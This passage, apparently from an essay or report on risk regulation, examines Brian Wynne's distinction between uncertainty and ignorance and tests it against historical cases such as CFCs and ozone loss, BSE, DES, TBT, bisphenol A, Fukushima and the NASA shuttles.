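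Wynne presents this as evidence that some senior scientists don't understand ignorance. The chair had a better case than that suggests, because his committee had to assess particular releases, and attaching the same warning to every piece of advice wouldn't help a minister choose between two crops. The law also gave him little discretion. In a report on a meeting that June, Davis recorded Grove-White's complaint that European rules allowed products onto the market unless they presented an identifiable risk.

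But the member hadn't asked him to predict anything. With a warning, ministers would have known what the advice left out. The committee could have made the warning specific by stating how new the inserted trait was, how long anyone had grown similar plants, and whether farmers could remove the crop if it caused trouble, all of which are factual questions that scientists can answer.

### Who will deal with the surprise

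Lancaster researchers who compared attitudes to GM crops and information technology found that members of the public asked about ignorance, which officials often keep quiet about because they expect the public to panic. Demos' *See-through Science* reports that policymakers tended to ask only what the risks were. Members of the public also asked what the unanticipated effects might be, who would be in charge of responding to them, and whether those people could be trusted. They were separating uncertainty about known harms from ignorance without using either term.

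This was a comparison of attitudes rather than a representative poll, so it doesn't show how many people think this way, and it came from Wynne's own university. Lynn Frewer, a psychologist whom Wynne quotes in his 2005 paper, similarly found that consumers accept uncertainty in food risk assessments and want officials to tell them about it. Wynne adds that reassurance can backfire when people are worried about unpredicted effects, because an official who replies only with figures for known risks seems to be denying that there will be any surprises.

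The public's question about who will respond to a surprise is a good one because officials can answer it without knowing what the surprise will be. For the refrigerant, they could name the agency with the power to stop sales, say who would pay to replace five million units, and publish how quickly the agency acted in earlier cases. A poor answer would be a reason to hesitate even if every listed risk were small.

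### Relativism, decisions and the appeal to ignorance

Critics worry that if all risk assessment contains social assumptions, nobody can say that one assessment is better than another. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans made a narrower criticism in 2002. They thought that the Cumbrian farmers deserved a hearing because they were uncertified experts, and that the case gave the general public no similar standing on technical questions. Wynne (2008) replied that such critics had mistaken the issue, because he was asking who decides what a public question is about as well as who has the knowledge to answer it.

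Wynne's answer works for the choice of questions, because a toxicologist has no special authority to decide that only illness counts. He doesn't need relativism about matters of fact, and the Cumbrian case would make little sense with it. The caesium stayed mobile in peat whatever anyone assumed, and measurements showed that the ministry was wrong. As early as 1984 he wrote that he wasn't arguing against formal risk assessment.

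A regulator might accept all of this and still not know what to approve. In 2019, Wynne advised treating precaution as normal wherever harm is possible, comparing each innovation with other ways of meeting the same need, and asking who benefits before accepting unpredictable effects. He could name only one law that treated benefits systematically, Norway's Gene Technology Act. His advice gives the regulator questions to put to an applicant, but no standard for how much benefit is enough. Precaution that applies to everything also can't distinguish a dangerous product from a safe one. Wynne conceded that his approach would require a great deal of public deliberation, and said that nobody yet knew whether that demand was reasonable.

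Like Stirling's matrix, Wynne's typology is open to appeals to ignorance that nobody can refute. Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, complained about people who invoke unknown unknowns to promote a course of action such as closing particle colliders. Their argument would work equally well against running any experiment and against closing it, since a ban may also have unforeseen effects, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

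Wynne's best reply is that ignorance varies even though nobody can measure it. He argued that, other things being equal, the faster companies try to earn money from lively but immature science, the more likely approved products are to bring surprises that risk assessors couldn't have imagined. This is a claim about which products deserve more suspicion, and evidence could disprove it by showing that products that went quickly from laboratory to market caused no more unexpected harm than slower ones.

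Wynne offered no such comparison. There is some evidence from medicines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the United States just before a legal deadline later had more safety problems than others. The Food and Drug Administration disputed their data, and the study was about hurried review, which is only part of what Wynne meant. His claim is still plausible, because slow effects take time to appear and independent researchers need time to look for them. If 5,000 homes had used the refrigerant for ten years before general sale, a fault that takes eight years to show would have turned up in 5,000 units instead of five million. But a local trial wouldn't reveal harms that appear only when the acid builds up across a whole country, and people who needed cooling in those ten years would have gone without it. Wynne wanted public debate about the speed of an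 innovation, which would at least let the people affected consider the harms of both speed and delay.

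## How ozone depletion, BSE and hormone-disrupting chemicals arrived as surprises

The European Environment Agency gave ozone holes and rare cancers as examples of the unpleasant surprises that come from ignorance. Whether a harm was a surprise depends on what people knew and when. Historians can usually establish what a product was tested for, when someone first named the harm, and what officials knew at each decision. A harm is no longer a matter of ignorance once someone names it, however unlikely it seems, but it is usually harder to date when it becomes a matter of risk.

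### CFCs and the ozone layer

Refrigerators of the 1920s used poisonous gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, began looking with two colleagues for a gas that was neither flammable nor toxic. They chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. The US Bureau of Mines kept dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs for weeks in air that was one-fifth CFC and found little lasting harm. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated both properties to an audience of chemists by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

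These tests were right for a leak in a kitchen. Nobody tested what happened to the gas once it escaped outdoors, and in 1930 there was no obvious reason to. CFCs were safe indoors because they hardly react with anything, but this also meant that nothing in the lower atmosphere would break them down.

James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, had built a detector that could measure a few parts per trillion of a substance in air. The Science Museum Group's *James Lovelock’s notebook from the RRS Shackleton voyage* describes how he took it towards Antarctica in 1971–72 and found CFCs in the air of both hemispheres. He published the results with two colleagues in 1973. According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, they reported that nearly all the gas ever produced of the two main CFCs was still in the atmosphere. They hoped to use the gases to trace the movement of air, and wrote that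 "the presence of these compounds constitutes no conceivable hazard."

The statement was correct about poisoning, since the air held only about 60 parts per trillion of the gas the three scientists had tracked. It was probably also accurate about what these well-informed scientists could conceive of in 1973. But a reader could easily take it to mean that there was no hazard.

People feared damage to the ozone layer before anyone connected it with refrigerators and spray cans. The layer, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer. The University of Leicester dates the first fears to 1970–71, when people worried that supersonic airliners such as Concorde would damage it.

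Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, made that connection with his colleague Mario Molina. Rowland (1987) recalled that in 1973 he had put a proposal to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had paid for his radiochemistry since 1956. The two men wanted to know where CFCs went in the end. They found nothing in the lower atmosphere that would remove them quickly, because the gases barely dissolve in water and the sunlight at that height can't split them. Over decades they drift up to between 20 and 40 kilometres, where stronger ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

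Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone, then loses it to a free oxygen atom and can start again. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it from this cycle.

Molina and Rowland published this mechanism in *Nature* in June 1974. They estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, which then held about five years' worth of production. If emissions continued at the same rate, the gas would accumulate until annual losses matched annual emissions. With a lifetime of 100 years, the air would then hold 100 years' worth of emissions, or 20 times the 1974 amount. Across their full range of lifetimes, they expected the amount to reach roughly 10 to 30 times the 1974 level. They also warned that any effect on ozone would keep growing for some time after scientists first detected it, because gas released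 at the ground takes years to rise.

Their paper turned ignorance into strict uncertainty. Scientists could now name the outcome and explain how it would happen, but nobody knew how large the loss would be. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual loss of about 7%, and in 1979 it forecast about 16%. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* reports that in 1982 the academy expected 5–7% if production continued at 1977 levels, and that by 1984 its forecast had fallen to 2–4%. Much of the change came from new laboratory measurements of reaction rates. Meanwhile, the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978 and the European Community agreed voluntary limits on production, but manufacturers kept using them in refrigerators. An official who followed the forecasts in 1984 could reasonably have thought that the problem was shrinking.

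In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their Halley station had been falling steeply every October. According to RealClimate, it fell from about 300 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone overhead) in the 1960s to below 200 in 1983. Forecasters had expected a worldwide loss of a few per cent, decades later, but a third of the ozone had already gone from one region in one season.

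The forecasts had left out reactions on cloud particles. Most chlorine in the upper atmosphere is held in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone. In the Antarctic winter, the air there gets cold enough for thin clouds to form, and the two compounds react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits this gas into atoms that destroy ozone. *Lagrangian simulation of ice particles and resulting dehydration* adds that larger particles sink and carry nitrogen with them. This prolongs the damage, because nitrogen compounds would otherwise bind the chlorine again.

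Wider error bars on the academy's figures would not have covered this, because every figure came from models in which gases reacted only with other gases. Molina and Rowland had noted in 1974 that their own calculations used only gas reactions, and that almost nothing was known about how chlorine might react on particles. But they named no harm that could follow, so the ozone hole remained a matter of ignorance until 1985. This gap in knowledge was close to what an earlier section called a "suspected unknown", and someone with a research budget could have investigated it.

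They also left out carbon tetrachloride, a common solvent, because they had no evidence that it lasted long in the air. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* estimates that instruments as good as today's satellites would first have detected human damage to ozone in the late 1950s, high above the tropics, and that carbon tetrachloride was the main cause. If this is right, the harm began nearly two decades before anyone described it.

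Governments signed the Vienna Convention, a framework for protecting the ozone layer, in March 1985, two months before Farman's paper. They agreed limits on CFCs in the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the hole. NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer* says the uncertainty lasted until expeditions in 1986 and 1987 had measured reactive chlorine over Antarctica. The Open University notes that the negotiators had no proof linking the hole to CFCs and no definitive example of damage to people or ecosystems. They therefore acted under strict uncertainty, though the proposed mechanism for ozone depletion had survived 13 years of testing.

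The expedition results moved the ozone hole from uncertainty towards risk in late 1987, because scientists could now work out how ozone would respond to a given amount of chlorine. These calculations are still approximate, and *Lagrangian simulation* reports that global models still often represent the polar clouds poorly.

### BSE and the comparison with scrapie

Renderers boil slaughterhouse waste down into fat and a protein-rich powder, which farmers had fed to livestock since at least the beginning of the twentieth century. People knew the practice could recycle germs. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone's *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, a British royal commission recommended minimum processing standards for this reason in 1979, but the incoming Conservative government dropped the proposal as unnecessary. It isn't clear that the standards would have stopped bovine spongiform encephalopathy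 (BSE), because the misfolded protein, or prion, that causes it survives heat that kills bacteria.

Scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, resembles Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) in people. In the mid-1970s the US Department of Agriculture decided that sheep and goats with scrapie, or exposed to it, should not go into human or animal food. It wanted to protect other flocks but was also concerned about a possible link with CJD. Britain did nothing similar. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone think a similar rule in Britain might have prevented the BSE epidemic if BSE began as scrapie, though nobody has established that it did.

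Before 1986, some people had considered that a brain disease might pass from farm animals to humans in food. No one had anticipated BSE, a new cattle disease that spread because cattle were fed the remains of other cattle. It spread unnoticed because infected animals take at least 30 months to show symptoms.

The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food officially acknowledged the first cases of BSE in November 1986. Its vets recognised immediately that people might catch the disease, and thought the chance acceptably small, so for them human infection was a strict uncertainty from the start. Others who needed to know remained ignorant for longer. The ministry created this institutional ignorance by restricting information about the disease, even within its own veterinary service. The government's Chief Medical Officer first heard of BSE in March 1988, 17 months after the ministry.

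Officials based their reassurance about BSE on its resemblance to scrapie, a disease of sheep. They reasoned that BSE had probably come from scrapie, and people had eaten sheep for centuries without any sign that scrapie caused CJD, so BSE was probably harmless to people too. But nobody knew that BSE had come from scrapie, and experiments had shown by 1987 that when a strain of scrapie jumps to a new species, scientists can't predict which species it will infect next. The comparison was a reasonable first guess, but officials couldn't use it to estimate the probability that BSE would infect people. A senior official wrote to colleagues in early 1988 that there was no evidence of human infection, "but we cannot say there is no risk".

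Slaughtering almost the entire national herd might have cost £12–15 billion. Keeping visibly sick animals out of food would have cost about £1.5 million in compensation, since farmers had reported only some 1,200 cases by mid-1988. Officials recommended the cheaper measure in February 1988, but the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, refused. His private secretary recorded that MacGregor couldn't see where the offsetting savings would come from and expected the measure to hurt exports.

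The ministry then set up a small expert committee under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. At its first meeting, on 20 June 1988, the committee insisted that sick cattle be kept out of the food chain. The same day, the ministry announced a ban on feeding cattle and sheep protein made from cattle and sheep. Pigs and poultry could still eat it, because they were the renderers' main market. Mills and farms handled both kinds of feed, so cattle went on eating traces of the banned protein for about six years. Researchers later showed that traces were enough to cause the disease when they infected cattle with as little as a milligram of diseased brain.

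Southwood's committee reported in February 1989 that the risk to people from BSE was remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. It recommended no controls on the brains of adult cattle that were infected but looked healthy. Southwood said in 1996 that the committee had considered a ban on all cattle brains "a no-goer", because the ministry already thought the committee's proposals revolutionary. The advice, which readers took to be purely scientific, therefore included a political judgement. The ministry banned brains and certain other offal in November 1989. By one estimate, people had by then eaten 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation period, counting only from mid-1988.

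Research could have tested the assumptions behind these decisions, but much of it started late:

| Question | Why the answer mattered | Work began |
|---|---|---|
| Can a cow pass BSE to her calf? | The offal ban exempted calves under six months | 1989 |
| Does feed containing scrapie give cattle BSE? | The comparison with scrapie depended on it | 1996 |
| How many apparently healthy cattle carry the infection? | It determined how much people were eating | 1999, and only in cattle barred from food |

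The European Environment Agency reports that cows did infect their calves. From 1990, vets also diagnosed BSE in domestic cats that had caught it from food. Cats don't catch scrapie, so even one confirmed case was strong evidence against the assumption that BSE behaved like scrapie. In May 1990 the government's advisers told ministers that nobody could categorically rule out a risk to people. But on 7 June the agriculture minister assured MPs that science had clearly shown British beef to be "perfectly safe".

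Ministers also said that the offal ban kept all dangerous material out of food. The officials who designed it had only meant to reduce exposure. They chose the banned tissues partly because these were easy to remove and worth little money, and they left out lymph nodes and nerves that probably carried the infection. Unannounced inspections in 1995 found 48% of slaughterhouses breaking the rules. A representative of the enforcement staff said they had been given the message that there probably wasn't a problem. This is indeterminacy in Wynne's sense, since the safety of beef depended on how carefully slaughtermen worked, and official reassurance gave them less reason to be careful.

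In 1995, doctors began to find an unusual form of CJD in young people. Domeneghetti recounts in *Did mad cow disease cause Brexit* that in March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons that BSE had crossed into humans, with ten cases confirmed. Tests in 1996 and 1997 showed that the new disease, variant CJD, matched BSE and differed from ordinary CJD. This settled that the hazard existed, but its size was still so uncertain in 1999 that the neurologist John Collinge thought there might be another 100 cases or up to a million.

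Deaths peaked at 28 in 2000 and then fell, which ruled out the worst forecasts and brought the problem much closer to risk. *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom* (Cleeland, 2018) reports 164 British deaths, 170,000 infected cattle and 4.4 million cattle killed as a precaution, although the national surveillance unit has counted 178 deaths. Some uncertainty remains, because a survey of stored appendixes, published in 2013, found the abnormal protein in about one Briton in 2,000, and nobody knows whether any of them will become ill.

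Van Zwanenberg and Millstone accuse the ministry of putting beef sales ahead of public health. The official inquiry under Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000, concluded instead that the government had been anxious to protect human health but had concentrated too much on reassuring the public. The two accounts mostly agree on the sequence of events. In both, officials had known for nearly ten years before Dorrell's announcement that BSE might infect people.

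### DES and the daughters of treated women

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that the chemist Charles Dodds and his colleagues made in London in 1938. It was cheap, and women could take it as a pill. In the 1940s the Boston researchers George and Olive Smith recommended it to prevent miscarriage, and doctors then prescribed it to millions of pregnant women. Those who assessed it checked whether it helped the pregnancy, harmed the mother or caused obvious defects in the newborn, but they did not look for diseases that the child might develop as an adult.

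In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues at the University of Chicago published a controlled trial of whether DES prevented miscarriage, as claimed. They gave DES to 840 pregnant women and a placebo to 806 others, and the women on DES had no fewer miscarriages. A later reanalysis found that the DES group had lost more babies. The European Environment Agency thinks people at the time failed to appreciate how harmful the drug was. Prescriptions declined only gradually, and companies kept selling it.

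Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at a Boston hospital saw several young women with a vaginal cancer that almost never occurs at that age. One patient's mother said she had taken DES during the pregnancy and asked whether it could be the cause. Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer followed up by comparing eight patients with 32 women of the same age born in the same hospitals. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, starting in the first three months of pregnancy, and none of the other 32 mothers had. The probability of all seven exposed women being among the eight patients by chance was about one in 2.3 million.

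The paper came out in April 1971, and that November the US Food and Drug Administration told doctors not to give DES to pregnant women. Some European countries took several years longer. The harm stopped being a matter of ignorance when the mother asked her question, and the study made the link convincing almost at once. Strict uncertainty was brief and mostly concerned the size of the danger. Herbst set up a registry of cases, and by the late 1970s the harm was a risk in the strict sense, because researchers could estimate that roughly one exposed daughter in 1,000 would develop the cancer.

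Doctors noticed the harm from DES only because the cancer it caused was so rare. Eight extra cases of a common disease in one city would not have attracted attention. Following up the babies in the Chicago trial would probably not have revealed the harm either. The 840 treated women would have had about 400 daughters, and at a rate of one case in 1,000, the researchers could have expected 0.4 of a case, some 20 years later. Doctors could still have prevented most of the later cancers if they had stopped prescribing DES when the trial showed that it didn't work.

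The European Environment Agency describes the effects of DES on the next generation as a "complete surprise". The cancer was a surprise, but the general possibility of harm was a little more foreseeable. Robert Greene and colleagues in Chicago had reported in 1939 that oestrogens given to pregnant rats altered the sexual organs of the offspring. A doctor who knew this work could have asked in 1947 what DES might do to a human foetus, but could not have predicted cancer.

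### TBT and the snails

Barnacles and weed slow a ship and raise its fuel bill. Tributyltin (TBT), a tin compound, kills them at very low concentrations, and paints containing it became popular with shipowners and yachtsmen in the 1970s. OSPAR's *Status and Trends in the Levels of Imposex in Marine Gastropods* explains that toxicologists in that decade looked for lethal effects over short periods. They didn't look for slow effects in animals that survived.

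For about a decade, biologists knew that some female sea snails were growing penises but were ignorant of the link with tributyltin (TBT). In 1970 Stephen Blaber described the condition, known as imposex, in dogwhelks in Plymouth Sound, and found many more affected females close to the harbour. An American researcher reported it in mud-snails the next year. In severe cases the new tissue blocks the female's egg duct, so she can't breed. Chemists couldn't yet measure TBT at the concentrations involved, and according to Santillo, Johnston and Langston in *Tributyltin (TBT) antifoulants*, researchers connected imposex with shipping only as their instruments improved in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

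Governments reacted when an industry suffered. Arcachon Bay on the French Atlantic coast produced 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes of oysters a year until the mid-1970s, while the number of pleasure boats there doubled to 15,000. Imposex had nearly wiped out a local snail, but this caused no concern because the snail ate oysters. Then from 1976 most of the oyster larvae died, and many adults grew shells so deformed that nobody would buy them. By 1981 the harvest had fallen to 3,000 tonnes. In 1982 France banned TBT paint on boats under 25 metres, a decision made under strict uncertainty because nobody had yet reliably surveyed TBT in the bay's water. The oyster beds recovered within a few years.

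Britain waited for measurements and then set a standard that was too weak. In 1985 the government adopted a target of 20 nanograms of TBT per litre of seawater, which it considered safe for marine life. Researchers soon found that TBT begins to sterilise female dogwhelks at 3 to 5 nanograms per litre and affects nearly all of them at 10. Water in marinas regularly contained more than 100. The government banned retail sales of TBT paint for small boats in May 1987 and replaced its target with a limit of 2 nanograms two years later. By then regulators could predict how a given concentration would affect dogwhelks, so the problem had become one of risk for this species. Officials had already treated it as one of risk in 1985, when they set a target ten times too high.

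The late-lessons editors say that nobody had envisaged TBT building up in top predators, yet researchers found residues in marine mammals. Biologists have recorded imposex in as many as 150 species. Officials had also thought that large ships mattered less because they operate far out at sea, until surveys of the open North Sea found more imposex where more ships passed. Coastal Wiki dates the worldwide ban on TBT paint for ships to 2008. Manufacturers had meanwhile turned to other chemicals, known as booster biocides, which Price and Readman, in *Booster biocide antifoulants*, note that people believed were less damaging. Later research found that these also pose environmental risks.

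Santillo and Johnston, both of Greenpeace, criticise the paint industry harshly, but the dates and concentrations they give come from published measurements. Manufacturers could hardly dispute that the snails had disappeared from some harbours.

### Dose, timing and bisphenol A

Assessors have traditionally assumed that harm depends on how much of a chemical someone takes in, and much less on when. The solvent calculation, for instance, used an average daily dose over a lifetime, as cancer risk assessments usually do. If someone is exposed for only ten weeks, in the womb, averaging over a 70-year life (3,640 weeks) makes the daily dose look 364 times smaller than it was. The averaging does no harm if the body responds the same way at every age. DES showed that it doesn't, because the drug harmed daughters while their organs were forming, whereas a grown woman could take the same pills without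 developing that cancer.

Hormones also work at extremely low concentrations, so a chemical that imitates one may have effects at doses far below those that poison an animal. Tests designed to detect poisoning can therefore miss the harm, both because they use adult animals and because they start with high doses. By 2013 the European Environment Agency was warning that even small doses could have devastating consequences for foetuses and young children, and it listed bisphenol A among the chemicals whose harm was still contested.

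Bisphenol A (BPA) is an ingredient of hard clear plastics and the linings of food cans. Unlike the effects of CFCs, its action on hormones was no surprise, because it had been discovered before most people were exposed to BPA. Dodds tested it as a possible oestrogen drug in 1936, two years before he made DES, and found that it worked weakly. Manufacturers began using it in plastics on a large scale in the 1950s, when anyone who had read his paper could have asked whether it would get into food.

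The strict uncertainty about small doses has lasted much longer. In 1997 Frederick vom Saal's group in Missouri reported enlarged prostates in male mice whose mothers had swallowed 2 micrograms of BPA per kilogram of body weight a day during pregnancy. The accepted safe level at the time was 50 micrograms. Other laboratories, some funded by industry, failed to reproduce the result, and the argument over low doses has continued since.

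The European Food Safety Authority set its limit for daily intake of bisphenol A at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight in 2006 and at 4 micrograms in 2015. In April 2023 it cut the limit to 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times lower than the 2015 figure. The new limit is based mainly on evidence that mice exposed in the womb and soon after birth had more of a type of immune cell involved in inflammation. The authority calculated that a dose that raised the number of these cells by 40% was equivalent to 8.2 nanograms per kilogram in humans, then divided by 50 as a safety margin and rounded the result. It concluded that people with average diets were taking in more than the new limit.

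Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disagreed and recommended a limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times higher. The European Medicines Agency also objected to the new figure. The disagreement comes partly from strict uncertainty about what happens in people. It also comes from ambiguity, since the experts differ over whether a change in the number of immune cells counts as a harm when nobody has shown that it leads to disease. BPA is still far from being a matter of risk, as the thousandfold gap between two competent agencies shows.

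The European Union acted without waiting for scientists to agree. It had banned BPA in babies' bottles in 2011, and in December 2024 the Commission adopted a ban on BPA in almost all materials that touch food. The ban took effect in January 2025, and manufacturers have 18 months to comply for most products and three years for some packaging. It also restricts other bisphenols that EU law classifies as hazardous, which makes it harder for manufacturers to replace BPA with a similar chemical that may affect hormones in the same way.

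## Did the worst harms come from ignorance or from ignored knowledge?

Nobody had identified ozone loss as a possible harm when CFCs came into use, but British officials had identified human infection with BSE as a possibility nearly ten years before they announced it. In their 2001 conclusions for the European Environment Agency, the late-lessons editors called ignorance "the source of inevitable surprises" and wrote that many of their 14 cases involved possibilities unknown at the time. They did not go as far as the many readers who take from the reports that unidentified harms are the greater danger. Their chairman, Harremoës (2003), in *The Need to Account for Uncertainty in Public Decision Making*, attributed the past century's environmental surprises to "either disregarded knowledge or outright ignorance", without saying which had done more damage. Stirling and Scott, in *Risky Advice*,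 grouped the Fukushima meltdowns and BP's 2010 oil spill with ozone depletion as "nasty technological surprises".

All this supports the modest claim that every assessment leaves something out and that serious harm sometimes follows. The stronger claim is that the worst harms come mostly from outcomes that assessments never listed, and less often from listed outcomes that assessors thought too unlikely or that officials neglected. If the stronger claim is true, a regulator with a limited budget should spend most of it preparing for surprises. Otherwise, she may do more good by acting on warnings she already has.

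### Institutional and societal ignorance

A decision-maker cannot tell institutional ignorance, where somebody else has the relevant information, from societal ignorance, where nobody does (Harremoës calls this communal ignorance). The editors found institutional ignorance in most of their cases and societal ignorance in many, so some cases showed both. Better communication can remedy institutional ignorance. For societal ignorance, the editors recommended scientific research and more diverse, adaptable technologies.

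MTBE, a petrol additive that American refiners used in place of lead, is a good example of institutional ignorance. Its assessors knew about engines, combustion and air pollution. When they approved it, information was already available that MTBE persists in groundwater and makes it taste and smell foul, but that information belonged to a different discipline. *Precautionary Limits to Environmental Science and Risk Management* (Sanderson and Solomon, 2003) uses the term "Type III error" for an accurate answer to the wrong question. The term seems to fit the MTBE assessment, which may well have been right about air pollution.

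In other cases the information reached the people in charge, and they discounted it. The editors listed asbestos, PCBs (industrial chlorine compounds once common in electrical equipment), the Great Lakes and sulphur dioxide as cases where decision-makers effectively ignored warnings for short-term economic and political reasons. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers were already wary of covering asbestos workers. Discounting such warnings isn't ignorance of either sort, and neither more research nor better communication would have been enough to fix it.

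### Sorting the 14 cases

The table sorts harms by what people knew about each one while the activity was in wide use. It lists harms instead of substances because a single substance can do several kinds of harm, so asbestos, PCBs and BSE each appear twice.

| Unimagined | Imagined but unquantified | Known and neglected |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs: ozone loss, until 1974 | BSE: infection of people, from 1986 | Radiation: injuries, from 1896 |
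| DES: cancer in patients' daughters, until the late 1960s | Antibiotics in feed: resistance in people, from the 1960s | Benzene: bone-marrow damage, from 1897 |
| TBT: infertile snails, until about 1980 | Growth hormones in cattle: harm to people who eat the meat | Asbestos: lung disease, from 1898 |
| Asbestos: mesothelioma, until 1959 | Fisheries: collapse of Canadian cod | PCBs: illness in workers, from the 1930s |
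| PCBs: spread through the environment, until the 1960s | Great Lakes: crashes in bird populations | Sulphur dioxide: acid damage abroad, from 1976 |
| BSE: the cattle disease itself, until 1986 | | MTBE: fouled groundwater, from the outset |

Six of the 17 harms were unimagined, too many to dismiss but too few to support the strong claim. Several of the classifications are debatable. The Great Lakes case is in the middle column because scientists disputed the cause of the crashes, although the editors also counted it among the ignored warnings. MTBE is in the right-hand column because the information existed, but if the assessors never saw it, the case could count as institutional ignorance.

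Even for CFCs, ignorance explains how the problem began but not most of what reached the atmosphere. When Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974, the atmosphere held about five years' worth of production. Governments took another 13 years to agree on limits. World production dipped during that time but then recovered, so manufacturers made roughly twice as much CFC in those years as the air had held in 1974.

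The speed of government action also counts against the strong claim. David Gee, writing for the European Environment Agency, points out that between four and seven cases of rare cancer or damaged sperm were enough to bring prompt action on DES and two industrial chemicals (vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP). But lung disease from asbestos had been on record for decades before governments acted effectively. Gee lists seven barriers to heeding early warnings and puts opposition from powerful corporations first. Ignorance appears only in the third, alongside complexity and scientific uncertainty. He puts the toll of late action on known hazards at "millions of lives and cases of disease", and gives no comparable figure for harms that nobody foresaw.

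### Events that were on the list

The 14 cases include no industrial accidents, which usually involve a different kind of failure. BP's rig in the Gulf of Mexico had a blowout preventer, so nobody could say that a blowout was unimaginable. For Fukushima and the American space programme, we can quantify how wrong the assessors were.

Tokyo Electric Power designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height measured at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. The company raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. Also in 2002, a government panel concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off that coast. It put the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch, or about 1 in 500 a year for that stretch. That is very high for an event that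 could disable a nuclear plant.

In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that such an earthquake off Fukushima would produce a wave of 15.7 metres. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. Managers doubted the panel's assumption and asked a society of civil engineers to study it, but built no new sea wall. On 11 March 2011 the water around those reactors reached about 15 metres.

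NASA managers' estimates were even less accurate. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at the agency to estimate the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers said about 1 in 100 and managers said about 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing two or more in 135 flights would have been about one in a million using the managers' estimate and 39% using the engineers'. Engineers had recorded damage to the type of rubber seal that failed on Challenger before the accident, and foam had fallen from the fuel tank on many flights before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

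Chemical assessors also underestimate the harms they list. The MTBE assessors underestimated how much would leak from tanks at petrol stations. Studies of workers can also understate a danger when researchers misjudge who was exposed. Suppose a chemical doubles the rate of a disease, half the workers handle it, and the records misclassify 20% of each group. The "exposed" group then has 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 times the normal rate, and the "unexposed" group has 1.2 times. The chemical seems to raise the rate by 50% instead of 100%, and a small study could easily miss the smaller increase.

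A defender of the strong claim can reply that a badly wrong probability often results from ignorance, because the assessor left something out of the model. This is partly right. Suppose there was a 1 in 100 chance that the NASA managers' reasoning was mistaken, in which case the engineers' figure was correct. The overall chance of losing a shuttle would be 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 9,000. That is 11 times the managers' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that they were mistaken. Assessors who report very small probabilities should therefore also say how likely their argument is to be wrong.

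But this reply can make any failure count as ignorance if the event is described narrowly enough. A tsunami over 10 metres was a listed hazard at Fukushima, but the magnitude 9 earthquake that caused it was larger than the panel had expected. Three Mile Island is just as hard to classify. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the official American study of 1975 put the chance of a similar accident between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor-year. Someone who relied on the 1 in 250 figure had little reason to be surprised in 1979, yet experts still argued over whether the study had described that particular chain of failures. Unless researchers fix the level of description before they look at the cases, each side can claim the same accident as evidence for its view.

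### Hindsight, selection and the meaning of "worst"

The historians who wrote the cases already knew how they ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. Readers who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory about a one in three chance, while those told that the British had won put it at more than half. A historian who knows that asbestos kills will likewise find the 1898 warning clearer than a factory inspector did at the time, when it was one of many complaints about dust.

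Japanese judges had the same difficulty with Fukushima. Criminal courts acquitted the power company's executives. In 2022 a civil court ordered four of them to pay about 13 trillion yen for failing to act on the tsunami warnings, and in 2025 an appeal court overturned the order. All the courts had the 15.7-metre calculation as evidence, but they disagreed about what a reasonable manager would have done with it.

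A separate problem is that the late-lessons collections consist mostly of disasters, so readers cannot tell from them how often early warnings prove correct. Suppose scientists issue warnings about 1,000 products and 50 of them prove harmful. An editor who collects the histories of those 50 will find an early warning in every one, just as she would if 950 had proved harmful.

The effect of selection on the comparison between ignorance and neglect is less clear. Asking every author for the first credible warning favours hazards that somebody had warned about. The collections also leave out any harm that scientists have never traced to its cause, such as a small rise in a common disease. Both effects would make ignorance look rarer than it is. But the collections contain few sudden accidents. Somebody has usually identified such accidents as possible beforehand, so their scarcity in the collections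 makes ignorance look more common than it is. Nobody knows how far these biases cancel out.

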